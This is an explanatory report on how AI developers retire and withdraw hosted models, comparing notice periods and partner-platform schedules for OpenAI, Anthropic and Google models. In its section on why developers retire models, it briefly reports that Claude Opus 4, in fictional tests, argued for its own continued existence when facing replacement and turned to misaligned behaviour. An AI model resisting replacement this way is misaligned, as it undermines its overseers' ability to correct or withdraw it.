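# Model retirements and how fast a deployed AI model can be withdrawn

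## What it means to withdraw a model that is being served

An AI developer retires an older model when it stops offering it to the people and companies that use it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both retire models several times a year and publish the dates beforehand. Developers also withdraw models without a schedule, sometimes within hours, when a model misbehaves or an authority orders them to stop. Planned retirements and sudden withdrawals use the same equipment.

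### How a hosted model answers a request

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. Most of the best-known commercial models are hosted, meaning the developer keeps the file, runs the model on servers and lets customers send requests over the internet.

A server can answer only if the model's weights are in the memory of its chips, usually GPUs, the processors on which most AI work runs. One chip is rarely enough. Anthropic said in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on faults in the Claude service, that it splits each model across tens of chips or more. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group spreads GLM-5.2, a model whose weights fill 373 gigabytes, over eight GPUs. Starting the model from scratch took between 244 and 277 seconds. One copy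 can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a provider runs many copies in several regions and changes their number with demand. *SageServe* (2025), a proposed control system for cloud providers, forecasts traffic and adds or removes copies in each region to match.

A gateway program in front of the copies reads the model name in each request and passes the request to a server that runs that model. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a shared research cluster whose gateway routes and meters requests but runs no model itself. Rarely used models load when someone requests them and unload when idle, so a model can be on offer while no chip holds its weights. Models can also stay deployed when no customers are using them. Shi and colleagues found that, of the roughly 4,000 GPUs Ant Group had assigned to a set of little-used models,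 about 3,000 belonged to services with no customer traffic. The company kept those services deployed for rollbacks and later tests.

Customers see none of this. Some use the developer's own platform, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through software that calls its programming interface (API). Others use a partner platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where another company offers the same model and may set its own retirement dates.

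### Snapshots, aliases and the stages of a model's life

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the developer chooses. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user noted that the alias gpt-4o pointed to that snapshot and asked when it had started doing so. Some aliases change often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, chat-latest began pointing to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and will continue to change regularly. Software that requests chat-latest may therefore get a different model from one week to the next, even if its own code hasn't changed. Putting an earlier version back under the same name is called a rollback.

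Withdrawing a model is complicated because a company can stop serving a snapshot while its alias keeps working, or drop the alias while the snapshot stays available under its dated name. OpenAI's 2026 list of upcoming shutdowns included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, the snapshot behind it. A developer who replied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* asked OpenAI to clarify whether the model itself would be shut down.

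OpenAI gives every model one of three states. An active model has no announced shutdown date. A deprecated model has one and works until then. A model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out nearly the same scheme, but adds a "legacy" stage for models that will get no more updates and uses "retired" instead of "shutdown". Amazon's term is "end of life". Deprecation is thus the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the point after which requests fail. OpenAI does not always follow this usage, and its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* uses "deprecated" for GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

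### Four acts that go by the name of withdrawal

Removing a model from a product's menu is the mildest form of withdrawal, because the model can still answer requests made through the API. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in February 2026, nothing changed for developers who called it through the API, as OpenAI (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from the menu on 11 March and also kept it available through the API.

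A provider goes further when it refuses requests. The gateway stops forwarding them to the model, and the software that sent them gets an error. OpenAI calls this "shutdown", and Anthropic calls the model "retired".

Unloading a model clears its weights from the chips so that the servers can run something else. In Ant Group's system, an engine stops admitting requests before it releases its memory, because otherwise a request could reach a server that no longer had the model loaded. Once the answers in progress are complete, the release takes about one second. The weights stay in the server's ordinary memory, and reloading GLM-5.2 from there took three to four and a half seconds.

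If the developer deletes every copy of the weights, nobody can restore the model except by training it again, which may not produce the same result.

To retire a model, a developer normally stops accepting requests for it on its standard platform and usually removes it from the menus. The developer tends to unload the model too, since freeing chips is a large part of the motive, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's definition requires this. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. Claude Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept serving it to all paying users of its app and, by request, on the API. Retirement does not normally include deleting the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation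 and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and OpenAI's definition of shutdown covers only requests.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes responses for developers who discover that a deployed model is dangerous. Under "shutdown" it lists full market removal, cutting the power to the part of the data centre that hosts the model, decommissioning (which includes destroying data and systems) and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Market removal amounts to refusing requests everywhere, cutting the power is a crude way to unload the model, and decommissioning covers deletion. The moratorium has no counterpart in an ordinary retirement, where nothing prevents the developer from redeploying the model.

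### Why developers retire models

The reason Anthropic gives most plainly for retiring models is server capacity. It needs room for new models, and the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. Chips are scarce enough for this to matter. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic statement that computing power is a constraint across the whole industry, and Techzine reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4.5 takes a lot of GPUs to run.

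The best figures on the waste come from Alibaba, whose cloud service hosts a large market of models. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 94.1% of the 779 models there received only 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs, or more than 5,000 chips. A developer may serve only a few dozen models of its own, but an unpopular old model ties up chips in the same way.

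The same research also weakens the argument. Xiang and colleagues built a system that lets many models share chips. When Alibaba tried it on tens of models, the number of GPUs needed fell from 1,192 to 213, though most of those models were smaller than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Shi and colleagues did test a large model with Ant Group's method, which keeps weights in ordinary memory so that a model nobody is using need not occupy GPUs at all. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz confirmed in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that full access to every old model would be impractical for now, and added that compromises exist, of which Opus 3 is an example.

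Upkeep is harder to reduce through engineering. In 2025 Anthropic served Claude on three families of chip, through its own API and two partner platforms, and had to validate any infrastructure change across all of them. Each extra model adds to that work. One of the faults in Anthropic's 2025 report, a compiler bug, clearly affected Claude Haiku 3.5, probably affected Opus 3 and was never reproduced on Sonnet 4, which illustrates the work of maintaining several generations at once.

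Both companies also say that newer models are safer. That may well be true, but neither company gives a safety finding as the reason for any entry in its list of retirements, and the claim reads as a general introduction to the dates. Anthropic lists a safety risk among the downsides of retiring models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, and it turned to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic also lists the loss to users who prefer an old model and to researchers who want to study one.

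### Four measures for comparing withdrawals

The notice interval is the time between the announcement of a withdrawal and its scheduled date. In routine retirements it ranges from about two weeks for some preview models to six months or more. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten it when safety or compliance concerns require it.

The execution interval is the time from the decision or order to withdraw a model immediately until requests to it fail. It excludes the time people spend noticing a problem and arguing about it, which may be much longer. Ant Group's figures suggest that the machines need only seconds, but getting a change to every server can take far longer if the company proceeds cautiously. Anthropic deployed a fix for a routing fault on 4 September 2025, finished the rollout to its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and reached Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. The fault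 affected a minority of requests, so this rollout is poor evidence of how fast the company could move under pressure. On 2 September, Anthropic identified a bad setting on its own servers that was corrupting Claude's answers and reversed it the same day.

Reach is the share of the places serving the model where the withdrawal takes effect. These places include the developer's app, its API, any dedicated capacity and each partner platform. Reach is a useful number only if someone can list them. That is generally not possible for openly published models, which O'Brien and colleagues leave out of their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

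The last measure, reversal, is whether the developer brought the model back, how soon, and for whom. Reversal depends heavily on which of the four acts took place. A model removed from a menu can return with a change of settings, and one unloaded from the chips can return within minutes, but a deleted model cannot return.

### An invented retirement

Suppose a developer announces on 2 March that it will retire a model on 2 September. The model runs in the developer's app, on its API and on one partner platform. At 10:00 on 2 September the head of operations gives the go-ahead, and engineers remove the snapshot from the gateways' lists of available models, region by region. By 10:25 every request for the model through the app or the API fails. The servers finish the answers they had begun, and by early afternoon they have a newer model loaded on their chips. The partner keeps serving the old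 model until 15 December. On 9 September, after complaints, the developer restores it in the app for paying subscribers.

In this case, the developer gave 184 days' notice, and the withdrawal itself took 25 minutes. On the retirement day, the developer withdrew the model from two of the three places where it was served, then restored it in one of those two a week later.

In a variation on this case, the developer's safety staff find at 16:00 on 20 April, seven weeks into the notice period, that the model gives working help with something very dangerous. The executives confer until 21:00, then order an emergency halt, meaning that they stop the model at once because they judge its continued operation dangerous. If the engineers do what they would have done in September, requests fail at 21:25. The execution interval is still 25 minutes, but the model stayed up for nearly five and a half hours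 after the discovery. Reach is still two places out of three unless someone at the partner company answers the phone.

Routine retirements give some evidence of how fast a developer could stop a dangerous model, but it is limited. Each retirement makes requests fail on a chosen day through the same gateways that an emergency halt would use. But the date is fixed months ahead and most customers have already left by then, so a retirement leaves out much of what would make an emergency halt hard. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more applications come to depend on it. The notice period exists to reduce that dependence, and in an emergency the developer would have to act while it was still in place.

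## The retirement schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a developer page listing model retirement dates. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise a minimum period of notice. Comparing that minimum with the notice given for each retirement shows whether the company kept its promise. The dates apply to each company's own API. Partner platforms and apps such as ChatGPT have separate timetables. For example, Microsoft's *Model lifecycle retirement* lists a retirement date of 6 February 2027 for GPT-5, eight weeks after OpenAI plans to shut it down.

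### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, meaning those it offers for ordinary commercial use. It promises at least three months for specialized variants, such as those adapted for chat, programming (the Codex line) and long research tasks. Models with "preview" in their names may be retired with much less notice, "such as 2 weeks", and OpenAI advises customers not to run business-critical services on them unless they can switch models quickly. These minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

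When OpenAI announces a retirement, it emails customers actively using the model and lists the retirement in its documentation. Software can also look up a model's shutdown date through the API, a feature developers had requested on OpenAI's forum. People who use a model through another company's product may not be notified. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that an AI plug-in in their publishing software may run on GPT-4o mini. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working on the same day as the original model.

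OpenAI can change the minimums by editing the page, and it did so in 2026. In early August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* had no separate class for image generation models. By mid-November OpenAI had moved them into the three-month class, and on 10 November it announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down on 10 February 2027. This gave customers 92 days' notice, though those who built on the model over the summer could reasonably have expected six months.

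OpenAI's notices since April 2026 work out as follows.

| Notice | Models | Shutdown | Days | Written minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | GPT-4, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, the first GPT-4o snapshot | 23 October 2026 | 184 | 6 months |
| 22 April 2026 | Chat, Codex and deep research variants | 23 July 2026 | 92 | 3 months |
| 8 May 2026 | gpt-5.2-chat-latest, gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 10 August 2026 | 94 | 3 months |
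| 2 June 2026 | gpt-image-1.5 and two other image models | 1 December 2026 | 182 | 6 months at the time |
| 11 June 2026 | GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, o3, o3-pro | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 6 months |
| 20 July 2026 | Audio and realtime voice models | 20 January 2027 | 184 | 6 months |
| 26 August 2026 | whisper-1 and other transcription models | 26 February 2027 | 184 | 6 months |
| 1 October 2026 | tts-1, tts-1-hd, gpt-4o-mini-tts (text to speech) | 6 January 2027 | 97 | Unclear |
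| 1 October 2026 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 nano | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 6 months |
| 1 October 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 April 2027 | 182 | 3 months |
| 14 October 2026 | Two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
| 5 November 2026 | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview | 1 February 2027 | 88 | About 2 weeks |
| 10 November 2026 | gpt-image-2 | 10 February 2027 | 92 | 3 months |

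Six calendar months come to between 181 and 184 days, so most of the long intervals match the policy. The June notice for image models fell one day short. OpenAI sometimes gives more notice than it promises, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex and the cyber preview. In the lists it published in August and November 2026, the shortest notice since April 2025 was 87 days, for codex-mini-latest in the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a preview on two weeks' notice, but it did not do so for any model on those lists.

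OpenAI does not list text-to-speech models in either its six-month or its three-month notice class. It gave them 97 days' notice, compared with 184 days for transcription models.

OpenAI sometimes gave longer notice in earlier years. According to the June 2026 version of its *Deprecations*, OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would retire GPT-4-32K, a version of GPT-4 that could take in longer texts, and gave customers a full year's notice. Eleven days later it closed the model to new customers but let existing ones keep using it. Closing a model to new customers reduces the number who will still depend on it when it is retired, without hurrying existing users.

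### The short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI gave the six months' notice its policy promises for GPT-5, announcing on 11 June 2026 that the model would shut down on 11 December. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. That gave customers three months, about half the promised notice.

OpenAI's documentation gives the six-month rule and the January date on the same page, without explaining the mismatch. On 30 October a developer opened a thread on OpenAI's forum titled "January 14, 2027 - Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, mini - without required notice". By mid-November it had 200 views and no replies. In another thread, a developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement existed that behaved the same way.

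Classifying these models as specialized variants doesn't explain the gap. In April OpenAI had given 184 days' notice for the first GPT-4o snapshot and for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, and there is no obvious reason to classify their close relatives differently six months later. The safety exception would permit a shorter interval, but OpenAI's page does not connect it with these models. Safety is also an unlikely reason, because a company that thought a model too dangerous to run for six more months would probably not run it for three.

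In an email that a forum user reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI wrote that it was making the April retirements to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. Either aim could justify retiring GPT-4o, but neither explains why the company halved the notice. Attentive customers might have seen the retirement coming, since OpenAI had said in January, when it announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, that the API would not change "at this time". However, it gave them no date to plan around.

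Three months may be enough for many customers, but changing models takes work. OpenAI recommends sending a representative sample of requests to the old and new models and comparing the answers, speed and cost before switching. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes what the move from GPT-5 involves. OpenAI does not reroute requests for a model it has shut down, so customers have to make the change themselves. For those who move from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement, input will cost four times as much and output two and a half times as much. Some customers will also have to change their code, because the newer models do not accept GPT-5's "minimal" setting for how long the model reasons.

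OpenAI also kept changing its recommended replacement for GPT-5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by August, GPT-6.1 Sol by mid-November and GPT-6.2 Sol by the start of December. A customer who began testing GPT-5.5 on the day of the notice was therefore testing a model that OpenAI would stop recommending well before the shutdown.

### Mistakes in OpenAI's lists

OpenAI's published dates are good evidence of when it warned customers, but weaker evidence of when requests failed. In August 2026, the same OpenAI page recorded gpt-4-1106-preview, an old GPT-4 snapshot, as shut down on 26 March and listed it for shutdown on 23 October. The page also recorded a text-to-speech snapshot, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, as shut down on 23 July, but in November it listed that snapshot as a working model with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027. Either OpenAI left these models running past their original dates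 or its records were wrong.

Customers have caught other mistakes. In the forum thread *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, a developer pointed out that OpenAI had announced it was retiring a model name it had apparently never used, since the real names all contained "preview". Another, in *Clarification needed*, asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the snapshot behind it was shut down. The April email needed a correction because text-embedding-3-small, a model that converts text into numbers computers can compare, was not being retired after all. When OpenAI emailed customers about the end of its text-to-speech models, some could not find the retirement in the documentation. By 18 November OpenAI had added it, with a notice date of 1 October.

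Mistakes like these make planning harder for customers. They reveal little about how well OpenAI controls the servers, since its engineers presumably work from a more exact list than the one in the public documentation. Outside reporting confirms that at least one large shutdown happened on schedule. On 27 October, Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI had switched off the older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October.

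### Anthropic's 60 days

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The minimum is the same for all such models. Its list of notices goes back to September 2024.

| Notice | Models | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2024 | Claude 1 and Claude Instant | 6 November 2024 | 63 |
| 21 January 2025 | Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
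| 30 June 2025 | Claude Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| 13 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (two snapshots) | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| 28 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| 19 December 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
| 19 February 2026 | Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| 14 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| 5 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
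| 30 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |

Anthropic has always met its minimum notice period, and Haiku 3 got exactly the minimum. The five notices since December 2025 each gave 60 to 62 days, about a third of what Claude 2 and Opus 3 got. Anthropic's first notice gave only 63 days, so the long notice periods of 2025 may have been the exception.

A shorter notice commitment is easier to keep. OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4o, which was well short of its own rule but longer than any notice Anthropic has given since December 2025.

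Anthropic gives customers some earlier warning by publishing a "Tentative retirement date" for each active model, before which it does not expect to retire the model. In mid-October 2026, these dates ranged from that month to October 2027. Anthropic retired both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the dates in their snapshot names. Once a retirement is under way, customers can download a record of their usage, broken down by model and access key, to find any program that still calls the old model.

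On 9 June 2026 Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its Mythos model, but listed its retirement date as "To be announced". Anthropic's own definition of a deprecated model includes a retirement date, yet four months later Mythos Preview still had none. The 60-day minimum notice may not protect its users either, because it covers "publicly released models" and Anthropic does not explain whether a preview counts. If it doesn't, the company could retire Mythos Preview at a day's notice.

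### Google's earliest possible dates

Google offers its Gemini models to developers through the Gemini API and to businesses through Google Cloud. For the Gemini API, the shutdown dates in Google's *Gemini deprecations* are the "earliest possible dates" on which Google might retire a model, whereas the dates in OpenAI's table are the days requests are due to fail. Google promises to tell users the exact date "with advance notice" but sets no minimum notice period.

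The earliest shutdown date often falls exactly a year after release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, on 7 May 2026 and listed 7 May 2027 as its earliest date. Gemini 2.5 Pro's earliest date was sixteen months after its release, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had no date when Google updated the page in June 2026.

Imagen 4, Google's image generator, shows how the earliest listed shutdown date can differ from the exact one. On 1 June 2026 the page listed 24 June as the earliest date for the three Imagen 4 models. On 15 June, according to the copy of Google's release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google announced that it would shut them down on 17 August. This gave customers 63 days' notice and 54 more days of service than the table had guaranteed. If Google had kept to 24 June, anyone waiting for the exact date would have had nine days' notice.

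According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, a stable model typically has a retirement date from the day of its release, and that date is the last day the model works. Google blocks new access one month earlier. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4-32K in 2024, but Google does it as a general rule and much closer to the retirement date.

Google's two services, Google Cloud and the Gemini API, have mostly had the same retirement dates. Google Cloud moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 16 October 2026, the date in the Gemini API's table. Both services also listed 2 October 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which generates pictures. On 14 September, Google Cloud postponed that model's retirement to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Under its one-month rule, Google Cloud should have blocked new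 access to the model on 2 September. Unless Google made the same change to the Gemini API, the model could run more than five months longer on Google Cloud.

Google has withdrawn previews the quickest. On 11 November 2025, it announced in the Gemini API's release notes that it would shut down two previews of Veo 3.0, its video generator, on 12 November and two experimental image models on 14 November. The Veo previews got one day's notice and the image models got three, compared with the two weeks that OpenAI gives as its example of a short interval. Google's table of shutdown dates also lists 12 November for the Veo previews. In September 2026, Google told developers that a preview of its Antigravity agent, a system that writes and runs code, would shut down on 5 October.

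The Veo shutdown came closer to the pace of an emergency withdrawal than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tables. Google was willing to cut off developers a day after telling them, at least for products it had labelled as previews. But the shutdown is weak evidence of how fast Google could act on a sudden discovery, because the company had presumably decided on it well before publishing the notice. A replacement, Veo 3.1, had been available since October.

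A developer can also withdraw a model without causing requests to fail. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces a notice that from 3 December 2026 Google would send requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to version 1.2 and charge the newer model's prices. The customer's program keeps working, but its answers come from a model the customer may never have tested. In an emergency, redirecting requests would disrupt customers less than an outage would, provided the developer had a safe model with enough spare capacity to handle the traffic.

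### What the safety exception commits a company to

OpenAI's page lets the company give less than its minimum notice when safety or compliance concerns call for a faster retirement. Anthropic's page and the Gemini API's have no exception for safety. OpenAI's page does not define "safety" or "compliance", though "compliance" presumably covers a court order or a regulator's demand. It also does not say who in the company decides that a concern is serious enough.

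The exception allows OpenAI to act quickly but does not require it to. Until at least August 2026, OpenAI also promised to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" if it had to retire a model early. By mid-November it had removed that promise. Read strictly, the promise had required OpenAI to warn customers before withdrawing a dangerous model whenever a warning was feasible, which might have delayed the withdrawal. Removing it leaves OpenAI freer to stop a model at once. That may not have been the purpose, since OpenAI had by then shortened the whole page and cut its list of past retirements.

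Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice has no exception, so read literally, any emergency withdrawal of a public model would break it. Anthropic would be unlikely to keep a dangerous model running for two months just to meet the minimum, and its customer contracts may well reserve a right to suspend service. But a customer who relied only on the retirement page would have no reason to expect a sudden withdrawal. Google's commitment is weaker, since the Gemini API page promises advance notice without saying how much. Google gave one day's notice for the Veo previews.

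All of these rules limit how quickly a company may retire a model, but none sets a deadline for withdrawing one after the company decides to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each take a month to withdraw a model they had found to be dangerous without breaking these policies. An emergency rule would need to set a deadline, probably in hours from the decision, by which requests to the model must fail. It would also have to name the places it covered, since a model can remain available on partner platforms and dedicated capacity after its developer shuts it down on its own service.

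## The same model on other companies' platforms

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, but customers of Amazon Bedrock could use it until 14 October. The dates differ because Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the services it operates: its API, Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, which offers Anthropic's service to customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon and Google operate Claude themselves on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and each sets its own schedule.

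AWS customers can use Claude through Claude Platform on AWS or through Bedrock, and the same model can retire on a different date on each. A company using Sonnet 4 through Claude Platform on AWS would have lost it in June, while one using it through Bedrock had another 121 days.

### Amazon Bedrock

A model on Bedrock is active, legacy or at end of life. "Legacy" at AWS means roughly what "deprecated" means at Anthropic and OpenAI. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models that launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026. AWS keeps these models for at least 12 months after launch, and each is legacy for at least six months before its end-of-life date. While a model is legacy, new customers can't start using it, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. Nobody can start new fine-tuning or reserve new capacity. After the end-of-life date, requests fail except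 for customers who have a private arrangement with the developer.

AWS also lets developers charge more for a model nearing retirement. If a model's end-of-life date falls after 1 February 2026, its legacy period has an ordinary phase of at least three months, then a "public extended access" phase of at least three more. The developer sets the price in the extended phase, and AWS tells customers to expect a higher one. Sonnet 4 entered this phase on 14 July 2026, four weeks after Anthropic had retired it on its own API, and Anthropic could charge more for it on AWS for the next three months.

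End-of-life dates on Bedrock also vary by region. AWS withdrew Claude Haiku 3 from most regions on 10 September 2026, but kept it until 13 November in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and until 27 November in central Canada. In these later regions AWS seems to have broken its own rule of leaving six months between making a model legacy and withdrawing it. It lists Haiku 3 as becoming legacy there on 10, 13 or 15 October, only 31 to 43 days before withdrawal. AWS seems to have done the same in the last regions serving Claude Sonnet 3, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. Customers may have had earlier warnings, since Anthropic had retired all these models months before, but AWS does not list any.

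AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out the policy for models launched on Bedrock on or after 7 September 2026. AWS now publishes a card for each model that commits, where applicable, to an earliest possible end-of-life date and a legacy period of either six months, which most models get, or 45 days. The new policy drops the extended access phase. The 45-day period is shorter than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises on its own platform, so a Claude model with that period could be withdrawn from Bedrock before Anthropic retires it on its own platform.

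The new terms can vary a lot, even between two OpenAI models. AWS launched GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock on 8 September 2026 and promises in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model will not reach end of life before 8 September 2027 and will have a legacy period of at least six months. GPT-6.1 Sol has no earliest end-of-life date on Bedrock and follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance.

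### Google Cloud

Google Cloud offers Claude and other partner models as a managed service. According to Google Cloud, customers send requests to its endpoints without managing servers. Google publishes end dates for individual models, without a general minimum notice period for partner models.

In practice, Google Cloud usually gives six months' notice before shutting down a Claude model. The June 2026 version of its *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists six Claude models, five of which got 181 to 183 days between Google's announcement and the shutdown. Google announced each of these five retirements four to 17 days after Anthropic announced its own. After Google's announcement, only existing customers could use the model.

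Google and Anthropic both announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3 on 30 June 2025. Google set a shutdown date of 1 August, 32 days later, while Anthropic kept the model on its API until 5 January 2026. Google gives no reason for the difference. It offered Opus 3 in only one American region, where the limit was 20 queries a minute, compared with 245 for the much smaller Haiku 3. Google may therefore have had few chips assigned to Opus 3 and few customers to move.

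### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Foundry as its own service, running on its Azure cloud. It fixes each model's retirement date on the day of launch. Microsoft normally sets the date 18 months ahead, closes the model to new customers after 12 months, and notifies existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. Preview models get at least 30 days' notice.

Microsoft counts from a model's launch to set its retirement date, while OpenAI counts from the announcement of the retirement, so either company's date can come first. GPT-5 launched in August 2025, so its retirement date on Microsoft's Foundry platform comes 57 days after OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 launched in April 2025, and their Foundry dates fell in October 2026, before OpenAI's.

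Microsoft tells customers that it does not grant extensions to retirement dates, but it does change the dates itself. In the spring of 2026 it made several much earlier. In April it listed GPT-5.4 for retirement on 5 September 2027 and GPT-5.3-Codex for 25 August 2027. By June it had moved both dates six months earlier, to 5 March and 25 February. According to Microsoft's policy, some developers set a 12-month life for their models instead of 18 months. Microsoft doesn't name them, but the new dates suggest that OpenAI is one.

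When Microsoft retires a model, it usually moves customers' deployments to a newer one. Customers whose deployments support automatic upgrades can choose to upgrade as soon as Microsoft names a new default version, to wait until the old version expires, or to refuse upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Customers with provisioned deployments, which reserve capacity, have to switch models themselves.

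Claude on Foundry works differently because Anthropic operates it. According to a summary of Microsoft's documentation in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, Anthropic runs the models on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. Virtualization Review (2026) reported in June that processing takes place in Azure and that Anthropic is responsible for the service-level agreement, the contractual promise about reliability.

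Anthropic's retirement dates should then apply on Foundry, but Microsoft's schedule did not match them. On 5 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, but that month Microsoft listed the model for retirement on 19 October, 75 days later. Microsoft gave the same October date for Sonnet 4.5 and two other Claude models. Anthropic later decided to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. The four models had come out months apart, so the shared date was probably a placeholder. A customer who planned around it could have unexpectedly lost access to Opus 4.1 in August.

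### GPT-4o's dates on Azure

Microsoft gave two GPT-4o snapshots different retirement dates depending on how a customer had deployed them. According to the April 2026 version of its retirement list, Microsoft retired the May and August 2024 snapshots on 31 March 2026 for Standard deployments, which run in one region. It moved the date to 1 October for all other types, including Global and Data Zone deployments, which can use chips in several regions, and provisioned deployments, which have reserved capacity. The November 2024 snapshot had a single date of 1 October.

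Microsoft therefore stopped all three snapshots before OpenAI did. OpenAI shut down the May snapshot on 23 October 2026, 22 days after the later Azure date and 206 days after the earlier one. It scheduled the August snapshot's shutdown for 14 January 2027, 105 and 289 days after those dates. By June, Microsoft's schedule listed only 1 October for all three, so anyone reading it then would not have learned about the March retirement.

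OpenAI stops fine-tuned versions together with the original model, but Microsoft lets customers run fine-tuned copies of the August snapshot until 1 October 2027, 260 days after OpenAI's shutdown. A company that had trained GPT-4o on its own examples could therefore lose the ordinary version on Azure in 2026 but keep its own for another year.

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 confused at least one Azure customer. Patel (2026) had seen that date and asked on Microsoft's forum whether the model would also disappear from Foundry, wanting to know before a live system went down. The reply explained that ChatGPT and Foundry had different timelines and that only the Foundry date mattered for Patel's software.

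### The gaps in days

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lets programmers choose among models from several developers in Copilot, its coding assistant. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside its own products. Its *AI models maintenance policy* lists the dates on which Databricks retires models.

The numbers in brackets are the days between the developer's date and the partner's. Microsoft's dates come from its lists of April to June 2026, and Google Cloud's from June.

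| Model | Developer's date | Partners that stop sooner | Partners that stop later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 | Google Cloud, 1 August 2025 (157) | |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | | Bedrock in Mumbai, Singapore, London and São Paulo, 13 November 2026 (480) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28 October 2025 | | Google Cloud, 19 February 2026 (114); Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, 13 November 2026 (381) |
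| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | | Databricks, 12 April 2026 (52); Google Cloud, 11 May 2026 (81); Bedrock in Mumbai and London, 13 November 2026 (267) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | | Google Cloud, 5 July 2026 (136) |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | | Google Cloud, 23 August 2026 (125); Bedrock in most regions, 10 September 2026 (143) |
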